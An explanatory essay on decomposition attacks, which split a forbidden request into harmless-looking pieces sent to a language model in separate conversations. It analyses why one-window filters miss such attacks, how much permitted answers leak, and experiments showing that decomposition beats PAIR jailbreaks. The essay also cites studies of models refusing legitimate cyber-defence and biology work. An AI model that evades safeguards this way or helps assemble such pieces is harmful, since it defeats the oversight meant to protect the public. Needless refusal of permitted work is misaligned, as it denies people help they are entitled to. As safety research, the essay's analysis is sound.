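# Why filters that see one context window at a time struggle against decomposed requests to language models

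## What a filter sees and what a decomposed request is

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. The most capable ones mostly run on computers their developers control, and people use them through a website, an app or a programming interface (API). Every request to these hosted models passes through the developer's systems, so the developer can refuse some requests, such as those for help building a weapon or breaking into a network. Developers do part of this with filters, which are separate classifiers that read a request or an answer and either allow or block it.

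A person who expects a refusal can break the task into smaller requests that look harmless, send them separately and combine the answers. Researchers call this a decomposition attack, and the split task is a decomposed request. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gave an early description of it under the name "mosaic prompts". Many filters can miss this kind of attack because they judge one conversation at a time, and no single conversation has to show what the pieces are for.

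### The layers of defence

Developers combine several safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes three layers for its GPT-6 Astra model: refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, and offline detection of misuse followed by action against the people responsible. Anthropic lists much the same for its Claude Fable 5 and adds controls on who gets access. How well each layer handles decomposed requests depends on which text it reads.

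Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline disallowed requests, including misleadingly worded ones. The trained model answers from its context window, which is the text available to it at that moment, usually one conversation or, for a model working as an agent, one session. The window doesn't include earlier conversations unless the service adds them.

Filters sit outside the model. An input filter reads what the user sends, and an output filter reads what the model produces, ideally before the user sees it. OpenAI's image generator has a simple version, with one check on all the text and images going in and another on the finished picture. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document on tests and safeguards published with the model, describes a more elaborate system. A fast classifier first decides whether the messages in a conversation touch on biology and chemistry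 or on cybersecurity. If they do, a slower model that reasons about safety places the response in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it counts as high-risk. For some higher-risk uses, other classifiers read the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while writing) instead of text, and pause the answer when they detect signs that harmful content is coming. A filter can also lead to an answer being steered instead of blocked, which Anthropic sometimes does by adding instructions to the model's prompt.

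Account-level review covers many conversations, so it could in principle detect a task that someone has spread over a week. When an account reaches a set risk threshold, OpenAI may send it for deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer, and may then restrict, suspend or ban it. The reviewers look for signs such as repeated attempts at forbidden work or a pattern of escalation. But whether an account reaches the threshold depends largely on what the real-time systems have flagged, and they have little to flag when each request looks acceptable.

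One layer can make up for a gap in another. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested a newer OpenAI model before its release in November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes an early variant that, with the outer classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests from a benchmark on evading biological screening. Every variant with the full production safeguards refused them. After SecureBio reported the gap, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Such backup works when a request is recognisably forbidden. It helps much less against a decomposed request if all the layers read the same window, because they all lack the same information.

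### Stateless and stateful

A stateless defence judges only the current context, while a stateful one also uses a record of earlier contexts. A filter that reads a whole conversation is still stateless if it starts afresh with the next one. A filter that keeps and uses a record of earlier requests is a monitor, although OpenAI also uses that word for its real-time filters.

According to *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), most language model services use stateless defences. But OpenAI now has a safeguard that combines safety signals across conversations, and it monitors more context for users it considers high-risk. State can also be absent simply because a request has no lasting conversation identifier. This is true of some API requests that reach a separate GPT-6 Astra system, which checks whether the model itself is overstepping its instructions.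 The system still checks these requests, but it cannot join them into one trajectory.

### Three conditions

Take a task that needs three pieces, A, B and C. It makes a decomposed request if three conditions hold:

1. The service would refuse the whole task if someone asked for it outright.
2. It would allow each of the requests for A, B and C on its own, from a user with no suspicious history.
3. The three answers together are enough to accomplish the task.

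Sun and colleagues use these conditions to choose the tasks for their experiments and add two more. No single request may be enough to complete the task, and the attacker's own, weaker model must be unable to do it without help from the guarded model.

The second condition distinguishes the problem from ordinary bad filtering. If the request for B were suspicious in itself, a better filter could block it and the task would fail.

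The third condition is harder to meet than it looks, because the attacker has to know what to ask for and how the answers fit together. Glukhov and colleagues give the extreme case of a forbidden text requested letter by letter. No useful service refuses to output a letter, but an attacker who could put the letters in the right order would already have the text. Splitting a forbidden task therefore helps only an attacker who can supply the plan but lacks something that the answers provide.

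Suppose an attacker splits a harmful task into A, B and C and asks for each in a separate conversation. Each of these subrequests is a fragment. The filter on the first conversation sees only the request for A and the answer. Other people also ask for A, and when the answer won't be used for anything harmful, theirs is a matched benign request. Blocking A turns these people away, while allowing it gives the attacker a third of the task. Sun and colleagues argue that better classification of the request alone cannot resolve this. In the extreme case, the two requests are word for word the same and differ only in what happens to the answer later, on somebody else's computer.

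Glukhov and colleagues point out in a footnote that Isaac Asimov had already described a very similar loophole in his Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human being. The chapter they cite, "A Motive Is Revealed", from the novel *The Naked Sun*, describes how several robots could together poison someone through acts that each seem innocent to the robot doing them. For example, one robot might mix a liquid into a drink, and another, which was not there for the mixing, might serve the glass. Only the person giving the orders knows the plan, so neither robot has knowingly broken a law, and an inspector who examined either one alone would find it in working order.

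### Attacks that look similar

Decomposition works differently from jailbreaking, though people often group them together. A jailbreak is a prompt, perhaps using a cover story or an odd format, that gets a model to produce an answer it is meant to refuse. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) bases its account of the threat on this difference. It distinguishes a "security adversary", who wins only if the model produces an output from a forbidden set, from an "inferential adversary", who wins by learning about a forbidden matter from whatever answers the model gives and can partly succeed.

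This affects how one should read the safety figures that companies publish. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had to adjust the refusal boundaries of the next models after their jailbreak resistance slipped. But the test measures how well a model keeps refusing prohibited requests when users try to get around its refusals. A model that refused every one of those prompts could still answer A, B and C, since none of the three is prohibited on its own.

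Gradual escalation inside one conversation is a closer relative. The user starts with something mild and goes a little further with each message, until the model gives an answer that it would have refused at the outset. OpenAI tests for this with automated attackers that probe a model over several turns and adjust to its replies. The forbidden answer does arrive in the end, and it arrives in a window that also holds the steps leading up to it. An output filter can judge the answer, and a filter that reads the whole conversation can judge the drift as well. (Someone can also put A, B and C into a single conversation. A filter that reads all of it then has every piece in view. Recognising what they add up to may be hard, but the evidence is there.)

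A user can also split a request more literally, by breaking a forbidden phrase into pieces inside a prompt for the model to rejoin, or can ask for an encoded answer. An output filter can catch a rejoined answer in plain language, but an encoded one may get past it. Glukhov and colleagues prove that no output filter can reliably rule out a hidden message if the user may hold a key that the filter lacks. Even then, the forbidden answer is in the window in disguised form. With a decomposed request, the window need not contain the forbidden answer in any form, because it may hold only the answer to one fragment.

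### Where the pieces can go

One risk OpenAI plans for with GPT-6 Astra is a user who combines "individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products, and tools", and companies have since reported real cases. How much a defender could find out, even with unlimited effort, depends on where the user sent the pieces of the request.

- Separate conversations on one account. The service may hold a record of all of them under one name, though a stateless filter does not consult it.
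- Several accounts that belong to one person. The requests still reach one service, but it may have no sign that they belong together.
- Several people who pool their answers. The accounts really do belong to different users, so even a perfect identity check would not join them.
- Models that different companies run. Each company has a part of the record, and none has the whole.
- A model that the asker has downloaded. It runs on the asker's own machine, so no company has a log of what it did, and the asker decides whether it has any filter at all.

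Attackers can combine these approaches. In the setup that Sun and colleagues study, a weaker local model splits the request and joins the results, and the hosted service supplies only the pieces that the local model cannot produce.

### Recall, false positives and attack success

Three easily confused measures recur in the research. Suppose 20 attackers each want a task that needs three pieces, A, B and C, and each attacker sends a separate request for each piece, which makes 60 fragments. Over the same period, ordinary users send 10,000 requests. A filter blocks 100 of the ordinary requests and six of the fragments, with each blocked fragment coming from a different attacker.

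The false positive rate is the share of benign requests that the filter wrongly flags, here 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of attacks that it catches, here 6 out of 20, or 30%. Recall depends on the unit counted, and by fragment it would be 6 out of 60, or 10%. The attack success rate is the share of protected tasks for which the attacker obtains every needed piece. Fourteen of the 20 attackers got all three pieces, so the rate is 70%. If the other six try again and get their missing piece, it rises to 100%, although the filter's log still shows six blocked attack requests. The log shows 106 blocked requests in total, and 100 of them came from benign users.

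Glukhov and colleagues note in their 2024 paper that research on jailbreaks uses "attack success rate" in another sense, to mean the share of attempts in which the model gives an explicitly forbidden output. By that measure, all twenty attackers failed, so the rate is 0%.

Making the filter stricter helps to some extent, but it causes more false positives. Anthropic sets its classifiers with what it calls a safety margin, so that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and it made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. False positives rise quickly when the filter has to stop decomposed requests. If it cannot distinguish fragments from matched benign requests, it blocks both at the same rate, p. An attacker with one try at each of three pieces then succeeds with probability (1 − p)³, assuming the blocks are independent. Reducing that probability to one half requires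 a p of about 21%, which means blocking about one in five of the ordinary people who want A, B or C.

Published figures show the same trade-off on a smaller scale, for single requests. OpenAI reports that in SecureBio's tests, GPT-6 Astra with its biology safeguards on refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio had marked for refusal, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of the benign ones, down from 99%. Tests like this require someone to decide in advance whether each request should be allowed or refused. The correct decision for a fragment on its own is to allow it, so a filter that allows A, B and C is scored as correct on all three.

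## Why acceptable answers can add up to a forbidden one

A filter can judge every text correctly and still fail to keep a forbidden result from the person who wants it. Glukhov and colleagues set out the reason in 2023. They begin by defining what a filter does. The developer decides on a set of permitted texts, P, and the filter is a function f that makes sure that whatever comes out belongs to P:

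f(x) = x if x is in P, and f(x) = x′ otherwise.

Here x is the text that goes in, and x′ is some permitted replacement, such as a polite refusal. The developer may define P by meaning, for example by excluding instructions for crimes, or by form, for example by excluding any text with a word from a list of slurs. The argument against the filter covers both kinds and has four premises:

1. The filter checks texts one at a time, and it guarantees only that each of them is in P.
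2. Some forbidden text w is a combination of permitted ones. In symbols, w = S(e1, …, en), where w is outside P, every part from e1 to en is inside it, and S is the structure, or the plan for putting the parts together.
3. The asker can get each part in a separate context window.
4. The asker supplies S and does the combining elsewhere.

If all four hold, w never passes through the filter. The filter checks each part, finds it in P and lets it out, and the asker then assembles the parts on their own. So enforcing P does not stop the asker from obtaining w. In the paper's worked example, the asker builds spyware from an ordinary-looking business email and two short functions with everyday uses.

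Acceptable answers can add up to a forbidden one even when the filter judges each of them correctly. Suppose a gatekeeper checks numbers one at a time and lets through only odd ones. Someone who collects a 3 and a 5 can add them to get 8, however good the gatekeeper is at recognising odd numbers. A better classifier doesn't help for the same reason, since each text was already classified correctly.

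When each part comes from its own context window, Glukhov and colleagues write, "other subexpressions and the structure S are inaccessible to the censorship mechanism". The other parts may well be in the developer's logs, where a filter with access could find them, but S may exist only in the asker's head.

The same paper also argues that no algorithm can decide in general whether a program is harmful, and that a user can hide a forbidden answer by having the model transform the text. The composition argument does not depend on either claim.

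### The same words for different purposes

The meaning of a request depends partly on what the asker will do with the answer, so reading the request more closely doesn't recover the missing context. The same question, word for word, about how a piece of malicious software survives a restart could come from a student preparing for an exam, an administrator cleaning an infected server, or an attacker who wants to copy the technique. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how people react to refusals, pairs everyday queries with both a harmless and a malicious motive and leaves the query itself unchanged. For example, the harmless motive for a query about lighting a fire without matches is a camping trip.

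The filter could take the user's stated purpose into account, but this helps mainly when the user admits to a harmful one. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, gives the example of a user who asks how to whittle a knife. The model should explain, but it should refuse if the user adds that the knife is for killing their sister. Such an admission is worth acting on, since few people have a reason to make one up, but an attacker can leave it out.

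A respectable purpose is easy to invent. Wybitul (2025) points out in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that safety systems usually infer a request's context from the request itself, which the attacker wrote. Anthropic accepts that its models typically cannot check what users say about themselves. It argues that an unverified reason can still make a harmful interpretation more or less likely, and that someone who lies to get help takes on part of the responsibility for the result. That seems right about responsibility, but it doesn't prevent someone from getting the answer by lying.

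Explaining a legitimate purpose can even make a model more likely to refuse. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 legitimate requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, counting vague answers and advice to consult a professional as refusals. When students mentioned being authorised, for example by saying they were on the defending team, the models refused 21.8% of requests, compared with 11.6% of the others. When the researchers reworded those requests to leave out the claim, refusals fell to 13.7%, which suggests that the gap did not arise mainly because students mentioned authorisation when asking for riskier things. The researchers suspect that the models had learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks, which often include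 them. Newer models may do better, but no model can verify the claim from the text alone.

If a filter cannot tell the senders of a message apart, it has to treat them all alike. Anthropic asks its model Claude to imagine 1,000 users sending the same message and to choose the best response to the whole group. Claude should refuse some tasks even if only one sender in a million would misuse them, and it can help with others even if most senders mean harm, provided the harm they could do is small. Anthropic adds that thinking in terms of policies can help when users split a harmful task into innocuous-looking pieces. This is plausible for a piece that hardly anyone needs for another reason. But if 999 of the 1,000 senders need the piece for ordinary work and it does little harm alone, the best policy is to answer everyone, including the one sender who is using it for the harmful task.

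Models also respond unevenly to purpose when the prompt does reveal it. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) wrote benign, ambiguous and malicious versions of 115 tasks, keeping the task and level of detail as constant as they could. They tested 20 models and had another model grade the answers. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B were about equally safe on average, but GPT-5.4 was safe on all three versions of a task more often. Such consistency helps against people who state or hint at a bad purpose, but someone sending fragments never has to send the malicious version, and the benchmark expects a good model to answer the benign one in full.

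### Who supplies the plan

The attacker has to supply the structure S, and Glukhov and colleagues concede that this is a strong assumption. They suggest that the attacker might learn S from the model itself. But a request for the plan of a forbidden task usually names the task, so a guarded model's filter can refuse it. The attacker could instead ask an unguarded model, which has no such filter.

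There is some evidence that models can split a harmful task into subtasks, so an attacker need not always be an expert planner. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a benchmark of 253 harmful tasks for AI agents, gave a model only the whole task and a description of the environment, and the model returned a list of subtasks, six on average. However, the tasks were designed to be very likely decomposable, so a model's success with them is weak evidence about harmful tasks in general.

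At about the same time, Begou and colleagues put the idea into practice by splitting up the task of creating phishing websites with ChatGPT, though they did not treat this as a general weakness of filters. *Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), the conference version of the 2023 paper, cites their work. Anyone who has seen a phishing website knows roughly what it contains, so the plan for one is not secret. The argument is much weaker when the plan is the difficult part. If the ingredients of a dangerous process are all in textbooks and only their combination is hard to work out, a filter that refuses to give the combination still offers some protection.

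### How small a piece can be

Taken literally, the second premise is true of every forbidden text, because any text can be broken down into letters. But an asker who can already spell out the text gains nothing from the letters, so the argument matters only when the asker couldn't produce w before getting the answers but can afterwards.

This limits how an attacker can divide a task. A larger piece gives the attacker more of the answer, but it also resembles the forbidden whole more closely, so a filter can refuse it more easily. A smaller piece is more likely to pass, but it requires the attacker to know more already. The attacker needs a division in which every piece is acceptable and the attacker still learns something from them together. Many programming tasks can probably be divided this way, because programmers routinely build software from general-purpose parts. A task that depends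 on a single closely guarded fact may not be divisible this way, since any piece containing the fact is itself forbidden.

The paper describes one extreme case in which tiny pieces carry real information. The model itself works out the forbidden text and releases one bit of it per conversation, so the user needs no prior knowledge of the text. An output filter would not flag any of the replies. But each request has to refer somehow to the forbidden text, which an input filter could detect, and Glukhov and colleagues note that the attack relies on weak input filtering. It is therefore a poor example of a decomposed request, where the questions are as acceptable as the answers.

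### Taking a piece away from everyone

A developer can also attack the second premise by making P smaller. If a task needs A, B and C, refusing C is enough, provided that no other split avoids C and the attacker can't get it elsewhere. It makes sense to refuse a piece that has few innocent uses. The researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that safety is not a property of a model. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to them, accepts much of what they wrote but argues that some safety measures do make sense at the level of the model, while others belong in the surrounding system or the setting in which people use it. Refusing a piece with few innocent uses is a fair candidate for a measure at the level of the model.

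Most fragments are harder to ban because ordinary users want them too. Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Fable 5. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false positives. It continued to bar dual-use work such as virology and toxicology, so the restrictions still affect legitimate researchers in those fields. We can't tell from this change how many of the blocked requests were fragments, if any, but it shows how much ordinary work a broad ban can catch, and a ban on fragments would have to be broad.

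Models can also refuse requests where help is most useful. In the cyber defence competition, Campbell and colleagues found that models refused no requests about reading logs, but refused 34.3% of requests about analysing malicious software and 43.8% about making systems harder to break into, the two highest rates. Both of these tasks require defenders to discuss what attackers do. As the researchers point out, attackers can switch to a model that doesn't refuse, while defenders inside an organisation may have to use the guarded one.

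A milder option is to give everyone a less detailed answer. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, published with GPT-5 in 2025, describes training a model to be as helpful as it can within safety limits on the answer, rather than to choose between full help and refusal based on the user's apparent intent. Its example is a question about igniting fireworks, which could come from someone preparing a public display, a school project or a bomb. OpenAI's older o3 model supplied the technical details, while GPT-5 withheld them and referred the user to safety standards and the manufacturer's data. With this approach the model doesn't have to guess the user's intent, which it was badly placed to do, but the display organiser gets less help.

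The result still depends on judging one answer alone, and less detail does not always make an answer safe. Uppaal and colleagues found that high-level answers to ambiguous requests were often unsafe, because a general explanation can still reveal a useful mechanism or weak point. Answers that turned the request into a safer task and then helped with it were unsafe far less often. It is hard to see how this would work on a well-chosen fragment of a harmful request, because the fragment already looks like the safer task.

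Wybitul proposes instead that a classifier sort answers into risk categories and that the service release high-risk answers only to users with verified credentials, such as a confirmed post at a research institution. Wybitul expects this to prevent unauthorised users from carrying out decomposition attacks, but it would stop only attacks that need at least one restricted piece. The suggested starting scheme requires no verification for general programming or everyday queries, which would probably include the email and two functions in the spyware example. A verified user could also misuse their access.

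### Checking every combination

A developer could approve a fixed list of answers instead of removing pieces one by one. Glukhov and colleagues call their version of this prompt templates. An email assistant, for example, might have one template for requesting a meeting and another for reporting on a project, with slots for names and dates. A classifier picks the template that fits best, and the service returns only answers on the list. If the developer also restricts the inputs to a fixed list and makes the model deterministic, a lookup table can replace the model.

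With a finite list of approved answers, a developer can in principle check the combinations as well as the individual answers, which isn't possible with an open-ended chatbot. But even a list of 1,000 answers, which is tiny for a general assistant, contains about 166 million different sets of three and about 1.4 quadrillion sets of six. Someone would have to decide whether any plan could turn each set into something forbidden. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that the check could take unreasonable resources and that the lookup table would be far less useful than existing models. Even a complete check would cover only combinations of that service's own answers, and an attacker could add information from elsewhere. The approach looks more practical for a narrow product with a few dozen possible replies, especially if the replies go to software that cannot combine them in new ways.

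### How far the argument reaches

The argument applies directly to filters that judge single texts. Glukhov and colleagues set aside "global" methods, which draw on several sources of information at once, such as a user's inputs together with the model's outputs. They write that these methods would remain vulnerable to mosaic prompting, but don't prove it. They also leave out filters that read a model's internal activations. These filters seem to face the same problem if they retain nothing between conversations, since the activations for A may contain no trace of B or C.

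*Position* goes further and says that spreading the pieces over context windows, user accounts or public models makes it impossible to track and combine the context. This is too strong for separate windows on one account. A stateless filter can't see the other conversations because its developer built it that way. A service that keeps records can reassemble them, although it still has to infer the plan. The claim has more support for accounts that a service cannot link, where Sun and colleagues have since proved limits on what a defence can achieve from the request log.

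The other gap is that neither version of the paper estimates how much forbidden text has a useful split. The second premise requires only that some does. Glukhov and colleagues write that the practical risk has to be assessed case by case, and in the 2024 version they acknowledge that they focused on worst cases. One example is enough to show that a filter of this kind cannot guarantee safety, but the filter may still help, because an attacker who has to find the plan, choose the pieces and notice when one of them is wrong has a harder job than one who can simply ask. How much harder depends on what the permitted answers reveal, which Glukhov and another group of colleagues tried to measure in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*.

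## How much a series of harmless answers can reveal

Glukhov and colleagues measure how much permitted answers reveal by comparing what their inferential adversary believes about a forbidden question before and after it asks the model a series of permitted ones. If the adversary becomes more confident of the correct answer, information has leaked, even if a careful reviewer would have approved every reply.

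The developer still has to decide what counts as forbidden knowledge. For a multiple-choice question, it is the correct option. For a malware request, it is any text that contains working malware, which is much harder to specify.

### Measuring the leak

Suppose the attacker gives the correct forbidden answer a probability of p(before) at the start and p(after) at the end. The leakage is

p(after) × ln[p(after) / p(before)]

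where ln is the natural logarithm. The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. If the attacker's belief rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the leakage is 0.9 × ln 9, or about 1.98. If it rises from 0.001 to 0.009, the leakage is 0.009 × ln 9, or about 0.02.

The belief grew ninefold in both cases, so the logarithm alone would score both at about 2.2. Glukhov and colleagues multiply by the final belief because one attacker is now fairly sure of the right answer, while the other still gives it less than a 1% chance. They also considered counting right and wrong answers, but that would miss an attacker who started with a lucky guess and now has good reason to trust it.

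The measure counts only what the attacker learned from the model. An attacker who goes from 90% to 95% sure has gained about 0.05. The same replies can therefore reveal a lot to a novice, very little to an expert, and nothing to someone who can't understand them.

This measure also counts only movement towards forbidden answers. Mutual information, the standard measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, would count an attacker becoming certain of a harmless conclusion, which a developer has no reason to prevent.

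### Capping each answer

A developer could limit the leak by putting a mechanism between the model and the user that changes or withholds replies. In the scheme of Glukhov and colleagues, such a mechanism meets a cap of ε (epsilon) if one interaction leaks at most ε on average, for every question and for every attacker in a set the developer has specified. The average is over the randomness in the model's reply and in the mechanism.

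A cap on a whole series of questions would be more useful, but the developer would have to find the worst possible series, and there are far too many to check. Glukhov and colleagues therefore cap the single interaction and work out what follows for k of them. If the attacker uses separate context windows, the mechanism has to ignore history and treat the tenth question exactly like the first. Under that restriction, they prove that

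total leakage ≤ kε + D

where D measures how much the replies depend on one another once the forbidden answer is fixed. If D is zero, the caps simply add up, and ten replies that each leak at most 0.05 leak at most 0.5 together. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that this could happen when there is a single true answer and every reply follows from it by a fixed rule.

Fragments often don't work like that. Suppose a safe's one-digit code is the last digit of the sum of two other digits, and an attacker can ask for each of those digits separately. Either digit alone leaves all ten codes equally likely, so it leaks nothing, and a mechanism with a cap of zero could release both. Together they reveal the code. The attacker's belief in the correct code rises from 0.1 to 1, a leak of ln 10, or about 2.30, all of it in D. The theorem still holds, but capping each answer has not limited the total leak.

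*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) tests a similar situation, in which several AI agents each hold part of a private attribute, so no single agent can reveal it. Someone who combines the agents' innocuous answers can still infer the attribute.

A developer can deal with D by being more pessimistic about attackers. If the specified set of attackers includes someone who already has the first digit, releasing the second leaks 2.30 by itself, so the mechanism must almost always withhold it. The same goes for the first digit, so people who want either digit for an innocent reason will rarely get it. These results depend heavily on which attackers the developer plans for, and the developer can't derive that choice from the mathematics.

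The problem is easier when one gatekeeper sees every disclosure. *PlanTwin* (2026) describes a system that lets a cloud-hosted model plan tasks with only a partial view of a user's private data. Each detail about an object has a score for how much it reveals, and once the total reaches a set limit, the gatekeeper discloses nothing more about that object. With a limit of 2.3, for example, at least a tenth of the objects that fit the description at the start must still fit it at the end.

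*Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) gives a similar ledger for answers about a private document. A random six-digit code contains about 13.8 nats of information, and a budget of 4 nats per answer keeps the chance of guessing the code from one answer to at most 34%. But four answers could together disclose 16 nats, more than the code contains, so the ledger has to cover all the answers about the document, which a stateless filter cannot do.

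### Answering at random

Glukhov and colleagues give an example of a mechanism that meets the cap, adapted from a survey technique called randomised response. As the blog Educated Guesswork explains, each person secretly tosses a coin before answering an embarrassing question. Those who get heads say yes whatever the truth is, and the rest answer honestly. A yes then proves little about any one person, but the surveyor can still estimate the true share. If 55% say yes, it is about 2 × 55% − 100%, or 10%.

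In the version for language models, the mechanism sends the model's real reply with probability t and otherwise sends something safe, such as an empty message. To meet the cap, the developer sets t to ε divided by the most any single reply could leak, or to 1 if that amount is already within the cap.

Suppose one reply can leak up to 0.5, and the developer accepts a total leak of 0.5 from ten replies. If D is zero, each reply may leak 0.05 on average, so t is 0.05 / 0.5, or 0.1, and the mechanism releases one reply in ten. Ordinary users who ask the same kinds of questions also get one reply in ten, so the service is a tenth as useful to them.

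Even then, the cap limits only the average. An attacker who asks ten questions gets one reply on average, but about 26% of such attackers get two or more, and some of them may learn more than the developer intended.

The developer also has to know k in advance. An attacker with ten accounts can ask 100 questions instead of ten, which raises the limit on the total leak from 0.5 to 5. Releasing only one reply in a hundred would bring the limit back to 0.5, but the attacker could raise it again by opening more accounts. If the attacker spreads the questions over several companies, none of them knows k. Although the mechanism ignores what a user asked before, someone still has to count the questions, including repeats. A user who keeps resending a question needs ten tries on average to get a reply, which is the whole allowance.

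The version that Glukhov and colleagues published in 2025 keeps the composition theorem but doesn't describe this mechanism in its main text. The mechanism is probably best read as a demonstration that the cap can be achieved with some loss of usefulness, since few people would pay for an assistant that ignores nine questions out of ten.

### The cost to ordinary users

Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit for every mechanism that meets the cap, since a cleverer one might do better than random silence. They assume that ordinary users also want to learn something, and measure a reply's usefulness by how much information it gives them.

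The user can gain at most ε plus the smallest sum, across the forbidden questions, of two quantities. The first is how much of the user's own question would remain open to somebody who knew the forbidden answer. The second is how far the reply pushes an attacker towards permitted conclusions.

The cap hardly affects somebody who asks how to thicken a soup, because knowing how to make a weapon doesn't help answer that question. But a hospital toxicologist may want to know exactly what a poisoner wants to know. The forbidden answer would then fully answer the toxicologist's question, so a useful reply would have to either exceed the cap or steer attackers towards some harmless belief. It is hard to see how an accurate reply could do the second when both people are asking the same thing.

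The result shows that better engineering cannot make a mechanism fully help a toxicologist without helping a poisoner at all when both send the same words and the mechanism has no other information about them. It is only an upper bound on usefulness, so a developer can't use it to predict how useful a particular service will be.

### The parallel with data privacy

Glukhov and colleagues compare the problem to one that data privacy researchers had already met. Organisations that published records about people at first tried to protect those people by removing names and other direct identifiers. This failed because a combination of ordinary attributes can be unique to one person, even when no single attribute identifies anyone. Somebody with information from another source can then match the combination to a name.

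In differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork introduced in 2006, the publisher adds a controlled amount of random noise so that no one person's data makes much difference to the result. The publisher can then calculate a limit on the added risk to each person. According to the privacy blog *Ted is writing things*, everything you publish leaks something about individuals, but you can measure the leak and limit it whatever the attack. Glukhov and colleagues hope for a similar change in AI safety, from judging each answer as safe or unsafe to limiting what all the answers reveal together.

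The history also gives some reason not to assume that a few answers are harmless. Some people have argued that attacks on published statistics work only when an organisation releases a very large number of them from the same data. Another post on the blog *Ted is writing things* cites a series of recent papers and calls this and similar arguments overly optimistic.

The comparison explains the problem better than it suggests a solution. A statistics office mostly wants to publish facts about groups, and noise that hides one person barely changes an average over a million people. Users of a language model often want the same fact as an attacker, so noise that hides it from the attacker also hides it from them. A statistics office can also count all its releases from a dataset against one budget. If an AI company set a single budget for a dangerous topic, its millions of users would exhaust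 it almost at once. If it gave each account a separate budget, an attacker could open more accounts.

### What the 2024 experiment found

Glukhov and colleagues tested their measure on models from 2024. They took questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a multiple-choice test that stands in for dangerous knowledge. They kept the 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions that the filter Llama Guard 3 flagged as unsafe and so would have blocked if someone had asked them directly.

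The target was Llama 3.1 70B, with filters on its inputs and outputs. The attacker was a much smaller model, which wrote six subquestions in two rounds of three, collected the replies and then answered the original question. Its beliefs could be read directly from the probabilities it gave to the options before and after the attack. The experiment excluded questions on which the attacker was already about 97% sure of one option, and repeated the attack five times on each of the others.

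For comparison, they used PAIR, a jailbreak in which an attacking model keeps rewriting a prompt to get the target to answer. They scored both attacks by leakage.

| Attack | Attacker's model | Leakage, biology | Leakage, chemistry | Flags per attack, biology / chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Mistral 7B | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.34 / 0.30 |
| Decomposition | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.03 / 0.11 |
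| PAIR | Mistral 7B | 0.43 | 0.32 | 1.15 / 2.07 |
| PAIR | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.13 / 0.58 |

For scale, an attacker who starts with a blind guess among four options and ends up 81% sure of the right one has gained about 0.95. Decomposition leaked more than PAIR in all four comparisons, although for Mistral on chemistry the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.32). Decomposition also set off the filters less often. With Llama as the attacker, the biology attacks produced roughly one flag for every 30 attempts, which would give an account reviewer very little evidence.

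Glukhov and colleagues suspect that PAIR did worse because it has to find one prompt that gets past the filter and still draws a clear answer to a forbidden question. An attacker who decomposes the question can instead learn a little from every reply.

The version Glukhov and colleagues published in 2025 used more questions (126 in biology, 283 in chemistry and 335 in cybersecurity), three attacking models and four targets. Decomposition again leaked more on average and triggered fewer flags. It also worked against a target with extra refusal training and against one the researchers had put through "unlearning", training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. Unlearning had removed much of that knowledge, lowering the model's score on the full test from 66% to 37.5%.

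The attack also often failed. Some subquestions left out context the target needed, for example by asking about a program without including the code. Others repeated the forbidden question, in some cases probably because it asked for a single fact and couldn't be split.

A multiple-choice test also helps the attacker because its options show what to ask about. Experts did not consider the test's questions and answers explicitly dangerous, and choosing the right option requires much less ability than carrying out an attack. The leakage scores are good evidence that permitted answers can together reveal more than each does alone, but they tell us little about how much harm would follow.

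### Can anyone measure the worst case?

The experiment measured how much particular small models learned from one way of splitting questions. To set the cap, a developer needs to know the most that any reply could leak to any attacker in the specified set. An experiment gives only a lower limit on that figure, because a more skilful attacker might get more out of the same model. If a developer believes that a reply can leak at most 0.5 when the true figure is 1, the mechanism that releases one reply in ten leaks up to 0.1 per question, twice the intended cap of 0.05.

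Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, argue that an attacker needs at least log₂(1/δ) / I queries, where δ is the chance of failure the attacker accepts and I is the number of bits each query can leak. At 0.1 bits per query and a 1% chance of failure, the minimum is about 66 queries. They tested seven models with jailbreaks and with attempts to extract hidden instructions or recover text that a model had been trained to forget.

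When the attacks adapted to the replies, the number of queries needed was almost exactly inversely proportional to the estimated leakage. Attackers who saw only the answers needed about a thousand queries. Those who also saw the probabilities the model assigned to its words needed about a hundred, and those who saw its full reasoning needed a few dozen.

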